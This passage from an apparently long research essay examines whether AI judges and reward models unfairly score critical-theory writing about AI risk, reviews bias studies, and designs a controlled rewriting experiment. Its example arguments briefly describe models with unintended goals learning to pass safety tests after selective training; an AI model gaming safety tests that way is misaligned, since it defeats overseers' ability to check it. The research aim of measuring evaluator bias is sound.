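Reversing the order of two critiques that the expert scored 0.9 and 0.2 gives a loss of 0.7, while reversing two scored 0.5 and 0.4 gives a loss of only 0.1. GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080, GPT-4o 0.146 and random guessing 0.173. Among models from the same company, newer and larger ones generally did better, but letting a model reason at length first made little consistent difference.

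These results look more encouraging than those on TASTE, although the two scores aren't directly comparable. But part of the success may come from style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong and have a distinctive style, while critiques by models are disproportionately weak. A judge could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a critique. Emery Cooper also rated nearly every critique, and the ranking of models uses those ratings, so the standard of quality is largely one person's.

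The dataset has since become part of a larger effort by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), whose *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* combines three benchmarks of argument in areas such as philosophy and AI futurism, where experiments give little feedback. They hope that AI will help people understand and plan for its risks. If developers select models for high scores on this index, the experts' view of a good argument could affect how later models reason about AI risk. The list of subjects doesn't mention critical theory, so that view may come mainly from analytic philosophy, which values explicit premises and precise definitions.

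### Peer review

AI peer reviewers read complete papers, but most of the evidence on them comes from fields far from the humanities. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) examined the rules at 63 AI and language technology conferences and 48 medical journals. About half of the conferences allowed reviewers some use of AI, while 58% of the journals prohibited it. Only one conference and one journal ran their own AI reviewing. The conference, AAAI 2026, gave every main-track paper one labelled AI review. At most other venues a human formally makes the judgement, although Fichtl and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI.

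They also had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared the scores with those of the human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted papers minus rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | +1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | +0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 |

Qwen3 and Llama gave nearly every paper a high score, so a score such as 7.9 from either model was almost no help in predicting whether the conference accepted a paper. GPT-5 was also too generous, but its scores correlated at 0.62 with the human average.

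In the written reviews, human reviewers more often asked for clarification or changes to the text, while the models more often suggested further experiments or analyses. If a paper traces an idea through a company's founding documents, its author can clarify the argument, but a request for another experiment may make no sense. Fichtl and colleagues didn't study such papers. If models review them the same way, this would most likely matter at computing conferences that also accept critical work on AI.

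### Prejudice against unfamiliar voices

If a judge scored a critical account of AI risk differently from a technical one, it might be discounting an unfamiliar style, giving too much credit to learned-sounding prose, or correctly penalising claims that are vague or hard to test. Current evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. None of these studies compares scores for sound and flawed versions of the same argument in both registers, which could distinguish between them.

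The terms for the first reading come from *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), by the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. Fricker's main example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves people unable to make sense of their own experience or explain it to others. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, a woman who left her job because she was being harassed had difficulty explaining why.

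AI reviewers can judge a paper partly by who wrote it. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, repeatedly gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten scientific papers, changing only the invented author's name and university. In every field, the model gave the papers lower quality scores when the author came from one of two little-known public universities than when the author came from Harvard or Stanford. Revealing any author also reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

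Judging arguments by whether they fit an expected form could produce something like hermeneutical injustice. The proposals in TASTE all state a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. Someone who argues that "safety" has come to mean whatever a company can measure can state a problem but may have no deliverable. Even if a judge can interpret the vocabulary of critical theory, its scoring criteria may not credit what the argument achieves.

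Critical accounts of AI often rely on interviews with data workers and warehouse staff, who have much less power than the scholars who quote them. If an AI judge treats interviews as weak evidence by default, it discounts the workers' testimony along with the scholar's theory.

The best reply is that Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice requires prejudice against a kind of person, and academic theorists are an unlikely target. Howell and colleagues found a bias based on who the author is, not how they write, and it would have favored a theorist at Stanford. Their study also used an old model, GPT-4o-mini, and papers from the natural and social sciences. Fricker excludes innocent errors, so a low score given by mistake is not necessarily testimonial injustice. To show that the score was a mistake, one would have to show that the argument deserved more credit.

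### Too much credit for learned-sounding prose

The second reading predicts the opposite error, which human editors have also made. In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article by the physicist Alan Sokal, who then revealed that it was deliberate nonsense, written in the language of fashionable theory and flattering to the editors' views. Language models are trained on far more theory than any editor has read and can recognise its phrases in any combination. They also seem to favour technical wording more than people do, at least when medical or scientific terms replace simple ones.

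One of the largest errors in the dataset by Cooper and colleagues shows how a familiar pattern can mislead a judge. The position statement is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection to it, made in a critique, is that the first premise already contains an "ought".

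The objection fails because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral content comes from the second premise, that her beliefs, including her moral ones, are true. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, praising it for identifying a well-known fallacy. The critique resembles a standard and often correct objection, and the model gave it credit for that resemblance without checking whether the objection worked here.

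A judge with this habit could overrate an essay that finds "ideology" or "extraction" in all the expected places, and might score a clever imitation of a critique of AI companies as highly as a careful critique. On this reading, the greatest harm to the humanities would come from overly generous scores, because high marks for empty theory would make the marks useless for finding good work.

Opus 4 made its mistake over two sentences of plain English, so the mistake isn't evidence about how it judges learned-sounding prose. It could have made the same mistake with an engineering argument. Llama and Qwen gave their inflated scores to machine-learning papers, so that fault is also general. The preference for jargon appears mostly in reward models trained on one preference dataset, and the stronger judges seldom change a correct verdict because of terminology. A Sokal-style hoax against a current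 judge would test the reading more directly, if it included an equally empty technical paper for comparison.

### A fair penalty for vague claims

On the third reading, a lower mark would simply be correct. If a claim fits every possible outcome, no outcome can support it. Suppose that a reader starts out undecided about two claims. The first says that companies with more rivals spend less time on safety tests, and the reader thinks a set of company records would show this pattern with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Finding the pattern then raises the reader's confidence from 50% to:

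0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

The second claim is that competition disciplines the laboratories. If the reader thinks the claim's supporters would see discipline in the records with probability 0.9 whether or not it was there, confidence stays at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. A funder has good reason to prefer the first claim. The example proposal in TASTE is unusually testable because it states in advance which result would show that the extra information doesn't help an attacker.

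Vagueness also makes mistakes harder to find. Researchers who train AI systems to debate each other worry about obfuscated arguments, which are wrong but so tangled that nobody can find the error. Cooper and colleagues included clarity in their scoring partly for this reason. One of their measures ignores an expert's marks for strength and correctness when the expert gives a critique a very low mark for clarity, because a reader who can't tell what a critique claims can't judge whether it's right. A judge that marks down obscure prose may be applying the same sensible rule.

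But Cooper and colleagues define clarity as how unambiguous a text is after careful reading. Difficult prose can be precise on a second reading, and a judge that penalises the difficulty isn't measuring vagueness. Researchers can also easily test many critical claims, such as those about what a company pays its data workers, how much water a data centre uses, and who funded an institute.

Technical accounts of AI risk also make untestable claims. Baig and colleagues note that misalignment research often has to forecast the risks of future systems without ground truth to check the forecasts against. Carlsmith's six probabilities make disagreement easier to locate, but no experiment can show that the third should be 0.40 rather than 0.20. If judges penalized claims for being hard to test, they would mark down many forecasts of misaligned AI as well as the critique of AI companies. If they marked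 down only the critique, its lack of testability couldn't fully explain the lower score.

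## An experiment to test for a register penalty

To distinguish a register penalty from a misreading or a deserved low mark, an experiment needs some texts in which only the register changes and others in which only the argument changes. Existing methods are good enough to build such a set for arguments about AI risk.

Each argument has 12 versions, one for each combination of two framings (misaligned systems or concentrated power), three registers (technical, critical theory or plain essay) and two levels of soundness (intact or with one planted flaw).

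### One argument in twelve versions

The example claim is that a safety test is less informative once somebody has selected for passing it. In the misaligned-systems framing, the selection happens in training, because a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes. In the concentrated-power framing, it happens when a company chooses the tests for its own models. Each of the six rows in this table gives an invented opening with two possible endings, making twelve versions. Full versions would run to about 400 words.

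| Framing | Register | Opening | Sound ending | Flawed ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems | Technical | Training a model until it passes a safety test raises the pass rate of models with unintended goals. | A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety. | A pass is therefore evidence of danger. |
| Misaligned systems | Critical theory | The test manufactures the obedience it claims to discover. A system with other ends learns to perform submission. | Its passing therefore assures us of less. | Its passing is therefore a mark of danger. |
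| Misaligned systems | Plain essay | If you keep training a model until it passes the safety test, a model with bad goals will learn to pass as well. | So a pass should reassure us less. | So a pass is a sign of danger. |
| Concentrated power | Technical | A developer that selects its own safety tests will favour tests that its models pass, including unsafe models. | A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety. | A pass is therefore evidence of danger. |
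| Concentrated power | Critical theory | The firm that profits from the system also decides what counts as danger. It sets itself only the questions it can already answer. | Its passing therefore assures us of less. | Its passing is therefore a mark of danger. |
| Concentrated power | Plain essay | When a company picks the safety tests for its own models, it will mostly pick ones they can pass, safe or not. | So a pass should reassure us less. | So a pass is a sign of danger. |

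A numerical example shows that the flawed ending is wrong. Suppose that safe models pass an ordinary test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a model is safe should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% confident after it passes. If selection raises the pass rate of unsafe models to 80%, that confidence falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Passing is then almost no evidence of safety, but it would be evidence of danger only if unsafe models passed more often than safe ones, and the argument gives no reason to think they do.

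Other arguments should contain other flaws, such as mistaking an effect for its cause or changing the meaning of a word halfway through. Because each flaw appears in all three registers, no register gets only the easy ones. The earlier experiment with flaws planted in 40 papers had a human baseline but didn't vary the register.

A difference in score between the two framings wouldn't show bias by itself, because training to a test and choosing one's own tests are different causes, and a reader could reasonably find one better supported. Varying the framing shows whether the effect of register depends on the accusation. If critical theory loses points only when it is used to blame companies, a test limited to misaligned systems would miss the penalty.

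### Why one rewrite is not enough

Writing several hundred arguments in every register by hand would be slow, so a language model would have to do much of the rewriting. But a model asked to change one feature often changes others. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses answers that GPT-4 rewrote to add rich formatting or references, and warns that these rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer. When a judge scores such a rewrite differently from the original, any of the changes could be the cause.

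Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *RATE*, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. They have a model rewrite a text to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change that attribute back, and they compare the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original. Because the same model produced both, any side effect of rewriting that affects both equally should cancel.

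For register, one would take a technical original, have a model turn it into critical theory, and have the model turn that version back into technical prose. If R is the evaluator's score, the estimated advantage of the technical register is:

R(technical → theory → technical) − R(technical → theory)

For an original in critical theory, it is:

R(theory → technical) − R(theory → technical → theory)

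The two estimates may differ. Reber and colleagues found that removing an attribute from texts that have it can change the reward by a substantially different amount than adding it to texts that lack it, so the set should include originals written in each register.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't matter to a reward model, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typing errors, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing this rewrite with the original would suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the reward by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate for this review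 was zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure for their jargon pairs. Register is a harder case because the proof that RATE works depends on two assumptions: that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the register.

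A language model may well write critical theory less well than technical prose, which would break the first assumption. Suppose a judge has no register bias and scores an original text 7.0. The rewriter's polish adds 0.5 to everything it writes, but its clumsiness when writing theory subtracts 0.4. The technical rewrite then scores 7.5 and the theory rewrite 7.1, so RATE gives a register penalty of 0.4 that is entirely due to the clumsy writing. The second assumption fails if, for example, a judge rewards tidy structure in a report but not in an essay.

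Some texts cannot be sensibly rewritten with a different sentiment or register. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A table of pass rates might read just as strangely rewritten in the language of critical theory.

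A model that corrects typing errors without being asked may also repair a bad inference, so the researchers should plant any deliberate flaw after the last rewrite.

Experimenters should also measure what the rewriting changed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the hedged ones. The hedged versions therefore differed much more from the originals, which may be one reason hedging lowered scores more reliably than confidence raised them. In a follow-up, they added hedges to the confident versions without changing the surrounding text, and scores fell significantly with all three models they tested. If critical theory scored low in the experiment proposed here, similar edits could show whether its vocabulary, hedges or long sentences were responsible.

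### Human authors and a check on meaning

Mire and colleagues got conflicting results from African American English generated by rules and African American English written by people, so a test of register needs texts by people who write in each tradition. Human authors should write versions of about 100 of the arguments. Half of these arguments should come from technical safety researchers and half from critical theorists, so that neither register is always the original.

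A safety researcher, a critical theorist and an essayist should each write a version of the argument from a shared outline that lists the premises and the conclusion as short numbered statements. They shouldn't rewrite each other's prose. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) describes a machine version of this approach, in which a language model writes several abstracts from the same research content, each in a persona such as cautious, visionary or technical. Each register needs many writers, because otherwise a judge's preference for one gifted essayist would look like a preference for essays. Some people can write well in two registers, and their texts would help to separate the effect of skill from the effect of register.

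Readers from both traditions then check whether each version keeps the outline's meaning. Each reader gets one version, without the outline, and lists its premises and conclusion. A version passes if readers from each tradition recover every statement in the outline and find no important new claim. Both groups are needed because an engineer may not notice that "discipline" has lost its theoretical sense, and a theorist may not notice that a rate has become a total.

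Automatic measures can't replace these readers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared passages by converting them into lists of numbers that represent meaning. All four kinds of rewrite scored at least 0.997 for similarity to the originals, out of a maximum of 1, including the hedged versions, whose claims had arguably become weaker. Changing "weaker evidence of safety" to "evidence of danger" in a 400-word text would probably have little effect on such a score, even though that is the only difference between the sound version and the flawed one.

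Many critical theorists will object that their claims can't be preserved in another register. In *The Essay as Form* (1958), the philosopher Theodor Adorno attacked the idea that content is unaffected by how a writer presents it. On this view, a technical paraphrase of "the test manufactures the obedience it claims to discover" assumes that obedience is a property inside the model that a better instrument could measure, which the original sentence put in doubt. So the experiment would remove what was distinctive about the theory before the judge saw it.

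The objection is correct for some claims, and the check on meaning shows roughly how many. If theorists reject one pair in ten, the results cover most of the arguments in the set, but if they reject six in ten, the results apply only to the part of critical theory that translates easily, and the researchers should report them that way. Measuring a level gap requires the same argument in two registers, but the researchers can still use the rejected arguments to measure discrimination, which requires only a sound and a flawed version in one register. A critical theorist could write an untranslatable argument and a second version with one step broken, and the researchers could test whether the judge rates the flawed version lower.

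### What to calculate

Let S and F be the average scores of the sound and the flawed versions, with T for technical and C for critical theory. The two main quantities are:

level gap = ½(S_T + F_T) − ½(S_C + F_C)

loss of discrimination = (S_T − F_T) − (S_C − F_C)

A positive value of either means that critical theory does worse than technical prose. That isn't necessarily unfair, because a flaw may be harder for anyone to see in dense prose. The experiment therefore needs the same figures from people. One panel consists of technical researchers and the other of humanities scholars, and neither includes the authors. This table gives invented scores out of 10:

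| Rater | S_T | F_T | S_C | F_C | Level gap | Loss of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Technical panel | 7.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| Humanities panel | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Flaws in critical theory are harder for the technical panel to spot and easier for the humanities panel. The judge loses more discrimination than either panel, so the finding holds whichever panel is taken as the standard. If the judge's loss had been 0.5, it would have fallen between the panels, and the researchers could have said only that the judge was closer to one panel than to the other. They should report the judge's difference from each panel, not from the panels' average, which here is a loss of 0.1 and describes neither panel.

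Evaluators also use their scales differently, and a reward model's scores have no natural unit. A more comparable measure of discrimination is the share of sound-flawed pairs in which the evaluator scores the sound version higher, since guessing gives 50% on any scale.

A further comparison pairs a flawed technical version with a sound one written in the register of critical theory. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou and colleagues similarly made bad answers look better and good answers look worse. If a judge chooses the sound version when both are technical but prefers the flawed technical version in this mixed pair, register has outweighed the flaw.

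### When the experts disagree

Expert panels won't agree on everything, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement that matters most here. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of variation: people interpret an item differently, make careless mistakes, and have to pick a single answer when they think more than one is reasonable.

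The last of these can make a judge look biased when it isn't. Suppose the question is whether a conclusion follows, and the only answers are yes and no. Among the experts, 30% think only yes is reasonable, 30% think only no is, and 40% would accept either. If f is the chance that a person who would accept either says yes, then:

share answering yes = 0.3 + 0.4f

Cautious experts always say no when torn (f = 0), and 30% of them answer yes. A judge with the same views that always says yes when torn (f = 1) answers yes 70% of the time. The two appear to differ by 40 percentage points, although they disagree only about how to break a tie. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single forced answers can't reveal the underlying views unless the list of options covers every combination that a rater might find reasonable.

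Their remedy is to collect response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In their simulations, the rating format usually mattered more for picking a good judge than careless errors did, even with an error rate of 30%. One rating per item with a complete list of options worked as well as three ratings per item with an incomplete list. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

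In this experiment, each expert would say whether the conclusion follows, doesn't follow, or follows on one reasonable reading but not on another. They would also give the lowest and highest scores that a reasonable colleague could defend. The AI judges should answer in the same format, and a judge's score within a panel's usual range wouldn't count as an error by that panel's standard. If many readers on either side think a planted flaw is acceptable on a reasonable reading, the pair is a poor test of discrimination, and the researchers should analyse it separately.

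People and AI judges must also get the same instructions, and studies don't always ensure this. Chehbouni and colleagues traced how researchers had used SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at once and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies had AI judges use scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100 and score summaries one at a time or in pairs, and one study gave no definition of fluency. If a judge disagrees with people under such conditions, the cause may be that they had different instructions.

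### How many arguments

Suppose that the evaluator compares technical and critical-theory versions of equally good arguments. Without a preference, it should choose the technical version in 50% of pairs. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a true preference p, the usual approximation for the number of pairs is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

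Detecting a preference of 55% takes about 783 pairs, and detecting 60% takes about 194. Halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

These figures leave out ties. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave the confident and the hedged version of a paper the same score in 72% of cases. At that rate, 783 decisive pairs would require about 2,800 pairs in total. Scoring each text ten times and averaging the scores should break many of the ties.

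The formula also assumes independent pairs, and variants of one argument aren't independent. The twelve versions contain four pairs that differ only in being technical or critical theory, one for each combination of framing and soundness. If the selection argument happens to suit technical prose, all four pairs will probably lean the same way. With m pairs per argument and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of:

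1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. Detecting 55% then takes about 1,488 pairs from 372 arguments, and detecting 60% takes about 369 pairs from 93 arguments. If ρ were 1, the four pairs would be worth no more than one, and detecting 55% would take 783 arguments. Scoring the same argument repeatedly doesn't help with this, because it gives a precise answer about that argument but almost no information about critical theory in general. A pilot study should estimate ρ before anyone sets the final sample size.

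If ties are rare, 400 arguments with machine-written versions are therefore enough to detect a preference of about 55%, and 100 arguments with human-written versions are enough to detect one of about 60%. Detecting a loss of discrimination, such as a drop from 80% of flawed versions ranked correctly in technical prose to 70% in critical theory, requires about 294 independent sound-flawed pairs in each register. The human-written set has 200 per register, which is enough only to detect a drop to about 68%, so a null result in that set would not rule out a fairly serious loss.

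The analysis should give each argument its own baseline, so that an argument's unusual persuasiveness isn't mistaken for an effect of register. *Judging the Judges* does this for its 400 test items with a mixed-effects model, which estimates both the effects being studied and the variation between items. With that many items, the study could detect differences of about 4 to 5 percentage points between methods of judging.

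Human ratings would be the most expensive part. With three readers from each tradition for every text, 100 arguments in twelve versions need 7,200 ratings. No reader should see the same argument twice, since noticing a flaw once makes it easy to notice again. The ratings could be split among 36 readers from each tradition, with each reader rating one version of every argument. At ten minutes a text, the ratings would take 1,200 hours. An AI judge can score all twelve versions of an argument in separate conversations, because it carries no memory from one to the next.

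### Order, length and other controls

The judges should score texts individually and also compare them in pairs, since the two formats may give different results, as they did for tweets in AAE. Side-by-side comparison makes it obvious that the two texts share an argument, which could lead a judge to declare a tie or focus more on style.

In pairwise tests, each pair should appear in both orders. *Judging the Judges* counts a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. Its five judges showed hardly any preference for the first position (at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1), so swapping the order is mostly a precaution.

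Length needs more care, because judges differ in how they treat it. *Judging the Judges* includes pairs in which one answer is about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better. On the same scale, the preference for the longer answer was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Subtracting a standard length bonus would therefore correct one judge's scores but distort another's. It is better to keep all versions of an argument within about 10% of the same length and write them in paragraphs without headings or lists. A smaller test could then add headings to every register.

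Length limits may hurt a register that needs room to develop an idea, so some authors should also write at whatever length they like. Controlling for predictability raises a similar problem. If a model scores critical theory lower because it is harder to predict, adjusting for perplexity would remove the penalty from the results, although the author would still receive the lower score. The researchers should therefore report both the unadjusted gap in scores, which measures the effect on the author, and the adjusted gap, which helps to explain it.

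The judges also need two sets of instructions. One would ask them to rate only how well the conclusion follows from the premises, and the other would ask them to rate overall quality, as many real prompts do. A gap that appears only under the second set would be much easier to fix.

The experiment should test at least a dozen evaluators, including reward models and LLM judges from several companies. None should belong to the same family as the rewriting model, since judges tend to rate text from their own family more highly. Each evaluator's results should be analysed separately, because a penalty from one company's models and a bonus from another's could average to zero. But testing many evaluators makes false positives more likely. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Mire and colleagues, who tested 17 reward models,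 used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/17, the next smallest below 0.05/16, and so on.

Two further checks would show whether the experiment works. In one, the researchers tell a judge to favour technical style and see whether the analysis detects it, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did with their instruction about linguistic style. In the other, the judge compares two technical versions of the same argument by different authors. If its ratings of these differ as much as its ratings of the technical and critical-theory versions, the experiment is measuring ordinary variation between writers.

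### Results and readings, fixed in advance

With this many comparisons, someone could find support for almost any view after seeing the results. Before scoring the texts, the researchers should publish how they will interpret the results. In the table below, "too low" means below both panels' scores and "too high" means above both, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes the nearer panel's average. Results are for the human-written set unless the table mentions machine-written texts.

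A finding of no difference also needs a threshold for the smallest preference that would count as a difference. If an evaluator chose the technical version in exactly half of 783 independent pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 46.5% to 53.5%, which rules out a preference of 55%. With 100 independent pairs, the interval would run from about 40% to 60%, which does not rule out 55%.

| Result for an evaluator | Reading it supports |
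|---|---|
| Sound and flawed versions in critical theory are both too low, by similar amounts | The evaluator discounts the register itself |
| Flawed versions in critical theory are too high, and sound ones are about right | Learned-sounding prose gets too much credit |
| Sound versions in critical theory are too low, and flawed ones are too high | The evaluator can't follow arguments well in this register, even if its average looks fair |
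| Critical theory scores lower, by about as much as in both panels | The penalty is fair by both traditions' standards, perhaps because the prose made the claims vaguer |
| Scores match the technical panel but not the humanities panel | The evaluator applies technical researchers' standards, and whether that is unfair depends on the task |
| Critical theory and plain essays are both too low | The evaluator favours technical prose in general and has no special objection to theory |
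| Critical theory is too low only in the concentrated-power framing | The evaluator reacts to the combination of register and accusation |
| Machine-written theory scores low, but human-written theory does not | The evaluator marks down pastiche |
| The gap disappears after adjustment for length, hedging and perplexity | The penalty is real but probably works through those features |
| Some evaluators favour critical theory and others penalise it | There is no general register penalty, and each evaluator needs its own test |
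| No difference from either panel, and the interval excludes a 55% preference | Any penalty is too small to matter for most uses |
| No difference from either panel, but the interval includes a 55% preference | The experiment was too small to decide |
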